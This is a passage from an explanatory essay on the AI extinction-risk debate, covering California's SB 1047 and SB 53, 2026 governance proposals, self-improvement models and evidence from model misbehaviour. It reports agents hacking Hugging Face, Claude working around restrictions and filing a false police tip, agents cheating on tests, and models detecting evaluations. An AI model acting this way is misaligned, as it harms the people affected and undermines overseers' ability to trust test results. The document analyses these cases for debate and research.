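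The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) required a developer to write a safety plan before it started training a model and to be able to shut the model down completely. The bill also required yearly audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours and a new regulatory board, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. It planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute and allowed the state to sue a developer whose model caused critical harm.

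By the bill's final version, developers only had to be able to shut down models they directly controlled, the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. This addressed the concern that open-weight developers couldn't comply with the shutdown rule because nobody can switch off other people's copies. The rules on modified models were a bigger obstacle. Another company became responsible for a model if it spent at least $10 million modifying it (Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the threshold). Below that, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the modified version wouldn't cause a catastrophe. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so a company that published its weights could be held responsible for what strangers did with them. The easiest way to avoid this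 was to keep the weights private.

The bill's supporters had various reasons for backing it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell feared catastrophe. Musk supported it although it would have regulated his own AI company. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill together, and jointly published *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Encode Justice is a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action campaigns mostly on incomes and corporate power. Anthropic was lukewarm at first, but concluded after some amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

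LeCun was unusual among the opponents in making existential risk central to his objection. He wrote on X that regulating AI research rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few think tanks. Most of the others focused on the bill's practical effects. OpenAI wanted the federal government to set the rules and warned that companies might leave California. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought the bill's liability provisions would hurt open models and universities, while Ng wanted lawmakers to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the general technology. The California congresswoman Nancy Pelosi worried about the bill's effect on innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

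Li and OpenAI could oppose the bill without saying that catastrophe was implausible, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a warning about extinction the year before. But an argument about a law's harms still depends on some estimate of its benefits. Suppose a law removes a tenth of the risk of extinction. At 20%, the concerned group's median estimate in 2023, that would save 160 million expected lives, and a few companies leaving California would matter little by comparison. At LeCun's estimate of one in 100 million, it would save eight. A person can oppose the bill at either estimate, but at 20% they need to show that it wouldn't work.

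### The veto

The state Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 to 15. The technology industry lobbied intensely against it, partly because it might have become a national standard by default, according to *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom's official reasons had little in common with LeCun's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting.

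The first complaint implies that the bill was too narrow, and the second that it was too broad. Both could be true, since a law can cover the wrong things. But the first is an odd reason for a veto, because regulating the largest models wouldn't have stopped California from regulating others later. GZERO Media reported that Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thought the bill would mostly have required companies to have, publish and follow a safety policy.

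### What SB 53 kept

Newsom asked experts, including Li, to advise him on a better approach. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it before training and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
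| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits over critical harm | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's rules |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 also still covers catastrophic risks. Companies must explain how they assess risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These include a model evading its developer's control. Newsom could therefore sign a law that addresses loss of control without having to say how likely it is.

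Dropping the liability also removed most of the objection based on open weights. A company that publishes its weights can also publish a safety plan, and under SB 53 the state can't sue it merely because a stranger later misuses the model. The drawback is that the law mostly just requires a company with a bad plan to describe it honestly.

Newsom's change of sides mattered most. Anthropic moved from cautious approval of SB 1047 to public endorsement of the new bill. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised SB 1047, praised the restraint of the new bill's drafters. Meta had opposed the first bill but called the second a positive step once Newsom had signed it. None of them had to revise an estimate of extinction risk, because the main change was in the bill. Six weeks after the signing, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* jointly endorsed similar transparency measures.

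### A ban with very different supporters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The organisers listed several dangers besides extinction, including lost jobs and lost freedom, so one can't infer a signatory's p(doom) from their signature.

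Ball opposed such a ban in a debate with Tegmark that Shapira moderated. He expected it to have "tons of side effects" and to prevent a lot of wonderful things. When Shapira asked for their p(doom), Tegmark said his depended on whether governments would create anything like the FDA for AI. Ball said he didn't think OpenAI or any of its main rivals would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government. So they disagreed partly about whether companies would stop themselves, much as LeCun and Tegmark had in 2023. Ball's answer covers only release, but a model can do harm before then, as OpenAI's agents did during an internal test.

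In March 2026 the institute helped organise a broader document, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its 34 principles include labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal liability for some executives, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Russell and Bengio endorsed it alongside Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, also endorsed it, although she disagrees strongly with Russell about why AI needs controls and has long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the power of technology companies.

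The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69% of likely American voters agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists widely consider it safe, while 9% disagreed. This is weaker evidence of support for a law than it looks, because the institute was campaigning for the principles it asked about, and most people will agree that something called superintelligence should be safe first. The question also didn't mention any downsides, such as slower medical research or China taking the lead in AI.

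### The summer of 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoided creating a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both events and treats the result as licensing in practice.

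The withdrawal supported both sides of the argument over open weights. The government could remove Anthropic's models only because Anthropic held the weights, and people who fear dangerous models want that kind of removal to be possible. But the withdrawal also showed people who build businesses on AI that they can lose access to a closed model overnight. Willison thought that what happened to one of the models, Claude Fable 5, made it reasonable for the open-weights companies to worry about what the government might do next.

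*The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes more formal arrangements that three heads of AI companies proposed that summer, each based on an existing institution. Amodei wanted compulsory outside tests, modeled on aviation safety, with legal power to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Altman preferred a US-led international forum like the UN's nuclear agency. Görgen, an adviser to the Brazilian government, objected that the companies were designing their own regulators.

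Görgen was also unimpressed by "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement of 13 July signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. They warned of an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and called for institutions to steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. He complained that they hadn't given anyone a specific obligation. The statement is more about jobs than extinction, so skeptics about existential risk could easily sign it, but only if they expected AI to become very powerful soon.

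*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI company employees published on 28 July, was closer to the old dispute. It warned that automated AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and it asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing that progress. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easier to sign. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures from rival companies, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Almost half of the earliest signatories worked at Anthropic, to judge by the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day. Hubinger and Coxon were on it, and so was Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI. Ball had previously trusted the companies to restrain themselves and was now asking for a way to impose restraint,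 though he hadn't endorsed a ban.

OpenAI endorsed this statement as a company, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and had also signed the letter defending open weights. A company can support both, since most open models are behind the frontier. But if open models catch up, as Kimi K3 nearly did, an agreement among a few companies to slow down won't affect anyone who already has the weights and enough chips to improve them.

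### Why nobody slows down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the companies' leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that going first would put any one of them at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here are some invented scores for one company, where higher is better.

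| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| The company races | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the other company does, each company gets one point more by racing than by slowing down. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. If an agreement takes two points from any company that races, racing is worth only 2 points when the other slows down and 0 when it races, so slowing down becomes the better choice. The penalty works only if someone can tell which companies are racing.

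That is the purpose of the first step in a plan Amodei published in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous access like that of employees, so that they could check its promises. Next, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with government help because some forms of coordination may be illegal, and then to seek a global agreement. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the leaders of other large AI companies joined the call for a slowdown.

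Amodei was partly adopting a policy he had rejected. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had asked companies to pause the training of their most advanced models for at least six months. He still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared alignment research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because of the Hugging Face hack. His point about research is reasonable, but Tegmark had also wanted a pause to let regulation catch up. Three years later, *Pacing the Frontier* said the world still lacked the tools to govern the pace of AI.

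### Does the existential question still decide?

People's estimates of the risk determine their policy views less than they did when LeCun and Tegmark argued in Toronto. Some people who give similar estimates want different policies. Hubinger and Byrnes have both put the chance of extinction above 10%, though over different periods. Hubinger signed a request for tools to slow AI down, whereas in 2023 Byrnes weakly opposed a ban on large training runs. LeCun and Mitchell both thought the risk was tiny, but Mitchell supported regulation more than LeCun did.

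The incidents of 2026 also gave lawmakers reasons to act that a skeptic can accept while still expecting humanity to survive. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws pointed to agents that had cheated on tests and hacked real companies. They warned that if researchers can't reliably stop models from "going rogue", much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk.

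The more disruptive a measure is, the harder it is to support without taking a position on the risk of catastrophe. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. Losing those systems would be an enormous sacrifice if the danger is negligible, but perhaps a tolerable one at Hubinger's odds. Someone might also support the bill out of fear of unemployment, but taxes and benefits could deal with much of that problem without a ban.

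In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. This brought him closer to Amodei, who had written that such self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". They still disagree about whether to prohibit it, and Amodei's company is among those already pursuing it.

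## Which claims are as contested as ever?

Skeptics and the concerned still disagree sharply about whether greater intelligence would bring enough power to defeat humanity, whether AI could improve itself at a runaway pace, and whether misbehaviour in today's models is a warning about later ones. Evidence could settle all three questions, though perhaps not in time to be useful. They also disagree about which side has to prove its case, which depends mostly on standards of evidence, and about whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which depends partly on values.

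### Does intelligence bring power?

Tegmark told Griffiths that intelligence gives power, and that Alan Turing had thought in 1951 that people would probably lose control to machines. Tegmark's evidence was what humans have done to other species. People usually didn't set out to exterminate them, but they cut down a rainforest to make money, and the animals that lived there died out (The Hub). Campanella (2024), writing for Project Syndicate, used the example of gorillas, which share almost 98% of their genes with humans and are physically stronger. Humans, who are smarter, took over the world.

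Narayanan and Kapoor think this comparison measures the wrong thing. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that intelligence is hard to define across species, and that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters. They think people's power comes more from tools and knowledge than from biology. A person born 100,000 years ago had roughly our brain but couldn't have built a nuclear reactor. They see AI as another of these tools, so they expect progress in AI to make people more powerful too.

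They also predicted that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits how well anyone can do at such tasks, and that skilled people with simple software are already close to the limit.

The AI Futures Project answered that intelligence is vague only in close cases. Nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. It also saw no reason for the limit on forecasting to be near the human level. In 1980 the best known forecasters were professional pundits, but researchers later found that some amateurs did better, and that cleverly combined forecasts did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this was their own point, since people had improved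 by using better tools. They think forecasting is unlike chess, where a machine wins because it can calculate far more.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about where human power came from. But an AI that can write software, buy things and send messages has access to many of the same tools. People would have AI helping them too, so the outcome may depend on whether that AI stays loyal to them, which is part of the dispute over alignment.

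In another skeptical argument, Blake Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humans because it would depend on them for electricity and computer chips, much as humans depend on plants for oxygen. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that it could get resources by trading on financial markets or manipulating people. They rely heavily on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which they take to include skill at persuasion. Their reply is therefore convincing about a superintelligence but leaves open whether anyone will build one. The dependence Richards describes would also protect people only temporarily, because a machine that needs human workers has a reason to replace them with robots when it can.

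Both sides can cite events from 2026. AI proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but this gave it no power over mathematicians. When the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, the officials and the company held the power, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, their skill directly gave them access to other people's computers.

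None of these systems was far more capable than people in general, and the withdrawn models weren't trying to stay in use. A direct test would need a machine that was both far more capable and opposed to human wishes, and nobody should run that test. The predictions about elections and persuasion are much safer to check. If they proved wrong, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose part of their argument, but an AI that forecasts elections very well might still be unable to take over a country.

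### Can AI improve itself at a runaway pace?

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than any human could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project calls self-improvement its key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025, it expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted a gradual increase in automation, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agreed that there would be no sudden jump, but argued that gradual change can still be dangerously steep.

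Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the machine and a better design can't remove them. They also doubt that researchers are close to achieving self-improvement, because the field tends to crowd around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades. But in a footnote to their guide, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI does achieve self-improvement, which makes it a useful development for observers to watch.

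Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI can speed up 90 days of the work, but the other ten are spent on experiments that can't be sped up. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so research goes about five times as fast. If AI does its part 1,000 times as fast, the project still takes just over ten days. The table shows how much faster the whole project goes, depending on the share of the work that can't be sped up.

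| Share of the work that stays slow | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

If a fixed share of research work stays slow, it puts a ceiling on the speed of research. Making AI faster soon achieves almost nothing if that share is 30%, but it achieves a great deal if the share is only 1%. A runaway is possible only if the share keeps shrinking.

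*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model around this distinction, in which better technology makes AI more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Suppose that share starts at 30% and halves with each new generation of AI. The ceiling on the speedup then doubles each time, from 3.3 to 6.7 to 13, and exceeds 100 after five generations. But the model covers only the replacement of human thinking, and leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back.

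That shortage could be serious. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. An AI may think of experiments much faster than the available chips can run them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra thinking can make up for scarce computing. In their main model it does so easily, which would allow an intelligence explosion. In another model, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that matter, it hardly helps. They didn't have enough data to determine which model was right.

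Even full automation of AI research might not be enough to keep AI progress accelerating by itself, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether each improvement in AI leads to further improvements at least as large. The paper measures capability with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. It estimates that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if a one-point gain on this index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure since the launch of coding agents was around 9%.

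Dividing 9 by 15 gives 0.6, so very roughly each gain of 1% leads to a further gain of 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on. The total is

1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5%.

AI would then multiply the progress that people and new chips bring about, but it wouldn't cause runaway progress. At 15% or above, each gain would lead to another at least as large, without end. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they found ample evidence that the figure was rising. They also expect some growth spurts that fade. For example, if a program already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can double its speed only once.

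Other evidence from 2026 shows that AI progress is speeding up, but not that AI is the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which people invented. METR (2026) reported that newer models appear to speed up software developers, whereas early 2025 models had slowed experienced developers down. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss came later, and a backlog of human research may explain it.

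People at the leading companies take the possibility seriously. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that AI could conceivably bring a rapid succession of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan replied that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits, but agreed that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight.

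Better data could settle much of this dispute. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish, including how much they spend on experiments and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. But both camps could be partly right. AI might keep getting better at designing algorithms, which a computer can test quickly, while hospitals and factories change slowly. The AI Futures Project would then be right about AI research, and Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy, at least for a while.

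### What does misbehaviour in today's models show?

In 2023 the New York Times reported that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into the story and told Griffiths that this was "not at all what happened". GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even go online. A person asked it how it would solve a CAPTCHA, suggested using TaskRabbit (a site for hiring people to do odd jobs), and typed everything in.

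Her correction matters because the original story was frightening mainly when it suggested that GPT-4 had come up with the plan. The story isn't worthless, since GPT-4 does appear to have invented its excuse to the worker, that it had poor eyesight. But a model that makes up an excuse during a guided test is much less alarming than one that hires somebody on its own initiative.

Three years later, models could act online by themselves. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

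Mitchell's objection to the CAPTCHA story doesn't apply here, because nobody had to lead Claude through each step, though people had still chosen the tasks and connected the models to the internet. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the Philadelphia site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A skeptic can fairly describe this as engineers finding a fault and correcting it. But the police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

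For people worried about AI risk, the important fact is that Claude worked around restrictions. Russell's coffee robot also treats a restriction as an obstacle to its goal. The harm was small because the models could do little, and a more capable model with the same habit could do more harm. LeCun can answer that he expects a different kind of AI to replace language models, so their faults are weak evidence about machines of his own design.

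The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. In figures published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Some of the strongest models did best on these tests, which is evidence against the idea that more capable models always misbehave more. What developers do seems to make a large difference, which favours LeCun's view that safety is an engineering problem. But companies also release models that cheat in more than half of such tests, which is hard to reconcile with his belief that nobody will want to build unsafe machines. Even an agent that cheats in only 0.8% of jobs would cheat 8,000 times in a million jobs, though most of those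 cases would be nothing like a catastrophe.

A low score may also mislead if the model can tell it is being tested. In November 2026 METR's *Notes* described work by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor on 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. If a model cheats on 10% of real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will see it cheat in only 1% of runs.

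This is a good reason to distrust low scores, but the concerned can take it too far. If they take a high rate as proof that a model is dangerous and a low rate as proof that it is hiding something, no result could reassure them. Skeptics can make the opposite mistake by blaming every failure on a bad sandbox and counting every success as proof of safety.

Researchers could make progress by using tests that models can't distinguish from real work, and by following the same company's models over several generations. If cheating fell steadily in these tests, the concerned would have reason to worry less. It would be harder to learn how a machine behaves once it is powerful enough to resist correction, because no current model is that powerful. People would still have to extrapolate, and they differ in how much they trust extrapolation, as the forecasters did in 2023.

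### Who has to prove what?

Many skeptics think the burden of proof falls on those who predict something that has never happened. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that people have predicted self-improving and scheming machines for 60 years without either appearing, and that this should make everyone more skeptical of a near-term catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful, treating misalignment as a "speculative" risk but allowing that research might show it to be real.

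The 60-year argument is reasonable, but if the absence of warning signs makes a catastrophe less likely, their appearance must make it more likely. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of AI research, and agents had evaded restrictions to finish their tasks. Neither amounts to the runaway or the deliberate plot that people had predicted, but a skeptic who relied on the lack of any such signs in 2025 should be somewhat less confident now.

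Tegmark puts the burden of proof on AI companies, which he wants to face the same test as drug makers. The AI Futures Project objects to the whole idea of a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had thought the uncertainty about AI was different in kind from the uncertainty about nuclear war, but forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%.

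The AI Futures Project also recalled the start of the Covid pandemic, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought on 3 March 2020. One extended the curve of infections and expected a disaster. The other pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that the frightening forecasts relied on unproven assumptions. The first school was right, but one case doesn't show that such forecasts are usually right. The AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. Its better point is that people who are very unsure about a danger shouldn't act as if they were sure of being safe.

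Byrnes makes a similar point by imagining that astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships approaching Earth. Nobody would have a tested mathematical model of what the aliens would do, but it would be absurd to call the danger negligible for that reason. The example answers anyone who demands such a model before taking AI risk seriously. It is less helpful for deciding how seriously to take the risk, because everyone in the example can see the ships, while people in the AI debate dispute whether superintelligence is coming.

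Part of the confusion is that people want proof for different purposes. An aviation authority can ground an aircraft without believing it will crash, while a court must acquit a defendant who is probably guilty if there is reasonable doubt. Each sets its standard according to which mistake would be worse. The philosopher Huw Price applies this reasoning to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), arguing that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Someone who thinks a delay would cause many deaths by slowing medical research will want more proof before accepting a pause. Evidence can improve the estimates of both harms, but it can't determine how much risk a society should accept.

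Each side also distrusts the other's arguments when they have many steps. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a skeptical argument based on what they call checkpoints, points at which people could stop before a machine was able to destroy humanity. People would have to build the machine, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, perhaps give it access to weapons, and fail to switch it off. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof computer was not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk himself, though mainly from misuse.

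Suppose there are five checkpoints and people have an 80% chance of stopping the danger at each. If the checkpoints are independent, the chance that all five fail is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032,

or about one in 3,000. But a single cause could defeat all five. A machine might hide its aims until it no longer needed anyone's permission, or companies might ignore every warning because they were afraid of falling behind. If there is a 10% chance of something like that, the total risk is slightly above 10%, and adding more checkpoints hardly lowers it.

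The same problem affects those who list everything that must go right for humanity to survive. If one company found a reliable way to align its models, others could copy it, and several items on the list would go right together. Both sides therefore need to ask what could make several steps fail or succeed at once, rather than just count the steps. Researchers can investigate some of this, for example by studying whether one hidden flaw gets past several safeguards.

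Swoboda and colleagues accept that people will have chances to intervene, but they have little confidence in chances that come after a superintelligence exists. They also point out that Hinton's and LeCun's assessments differ so much that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. They take this as a reason for caution, but it is also a reason to doubt experts who are sure that only drastic measures will work.

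### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Mitchell made this argument in her opening and closing statements in Toronto. She repeated it to the Spanish newspaper El País in April 2024, saying that a focus on existential threats distracts from "things that are really important right now". She also told Griffiths that extreme scenarios could distort how people think about AI and even deprive humanity of some of AI's benefits. Whittaker put it more strongly in November 2025. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI*, she told a conference in Lisbon that AI was "already killing us today", and her examples included lost jobs and surveillance.

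Critics have suggested several ways the distraction might work. A 2023 editorial in Nature argued that stories of doom encourage countries to race each other and let a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes an essay from the magazine Noema, which similarly argues that if everyone believes superintelligence is about to arrive, investors put in more money and governments put off regulation to avoid holding back their own companies.

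Byrnes replied that by this logic every problem distracts from every other, so climate change would be a distraction from obesity. He also noticed that Mitchell's argument assumes an answer to the motion being debated. If the chance of extinction is as high as he believes, it deserves attention even if other problems get less, and if the chance is practically nil, nobody should spend time on it. He was right that the argument can't show that the risk is small. But someone who already has good reasons to think it is tiny can fairly complain about the attention it gets.

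Researchers have partly tested whether the distraction happens. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their finding that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about current harms.

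This is strong evidence against the simplest version of Mitchell's claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because the experiments didn't measure how governments and foundations divide their money, staff and time. A reader can worry about bioweapons without worrying less about biased hiring software, but a ministry with ten AI specialists can't assign all ten to each.

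Swoboda and colleagues looked at some evidence on institutions and found the distraction argument largely unsupported. They saw no sign that talk of extinction had caused the investment boom, for which ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks. Interest in AI ethics, judging by internet searches and funding, had held steady or grown. But these facts don't rule out that it would have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction. A better test would compare how similar agencies or foundations changed their spending after some of them took up existential risk. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

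The two concerns overlap in places. Byrnes pointed out that harmful recommendation algorithms and uncontrollable AI are both harder to deal with because nobody can easily see how large models reach their outputs, so research on that problem would help with both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can also worsen other existential risks. Disinformation, for instance, could leave a country less able to respond to a severe pandemic. Price asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

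But even when the concerns overlap, funders still have to choose between them. Money spent on cleaning biased training data can't also fund research into how a superhuman machine might deceive its testers. Two officials could agree on how likely each harm is and still divide a budget differently, because one thinks the people AI is harming now should come first and the other gives more weight to future people who might never be born.
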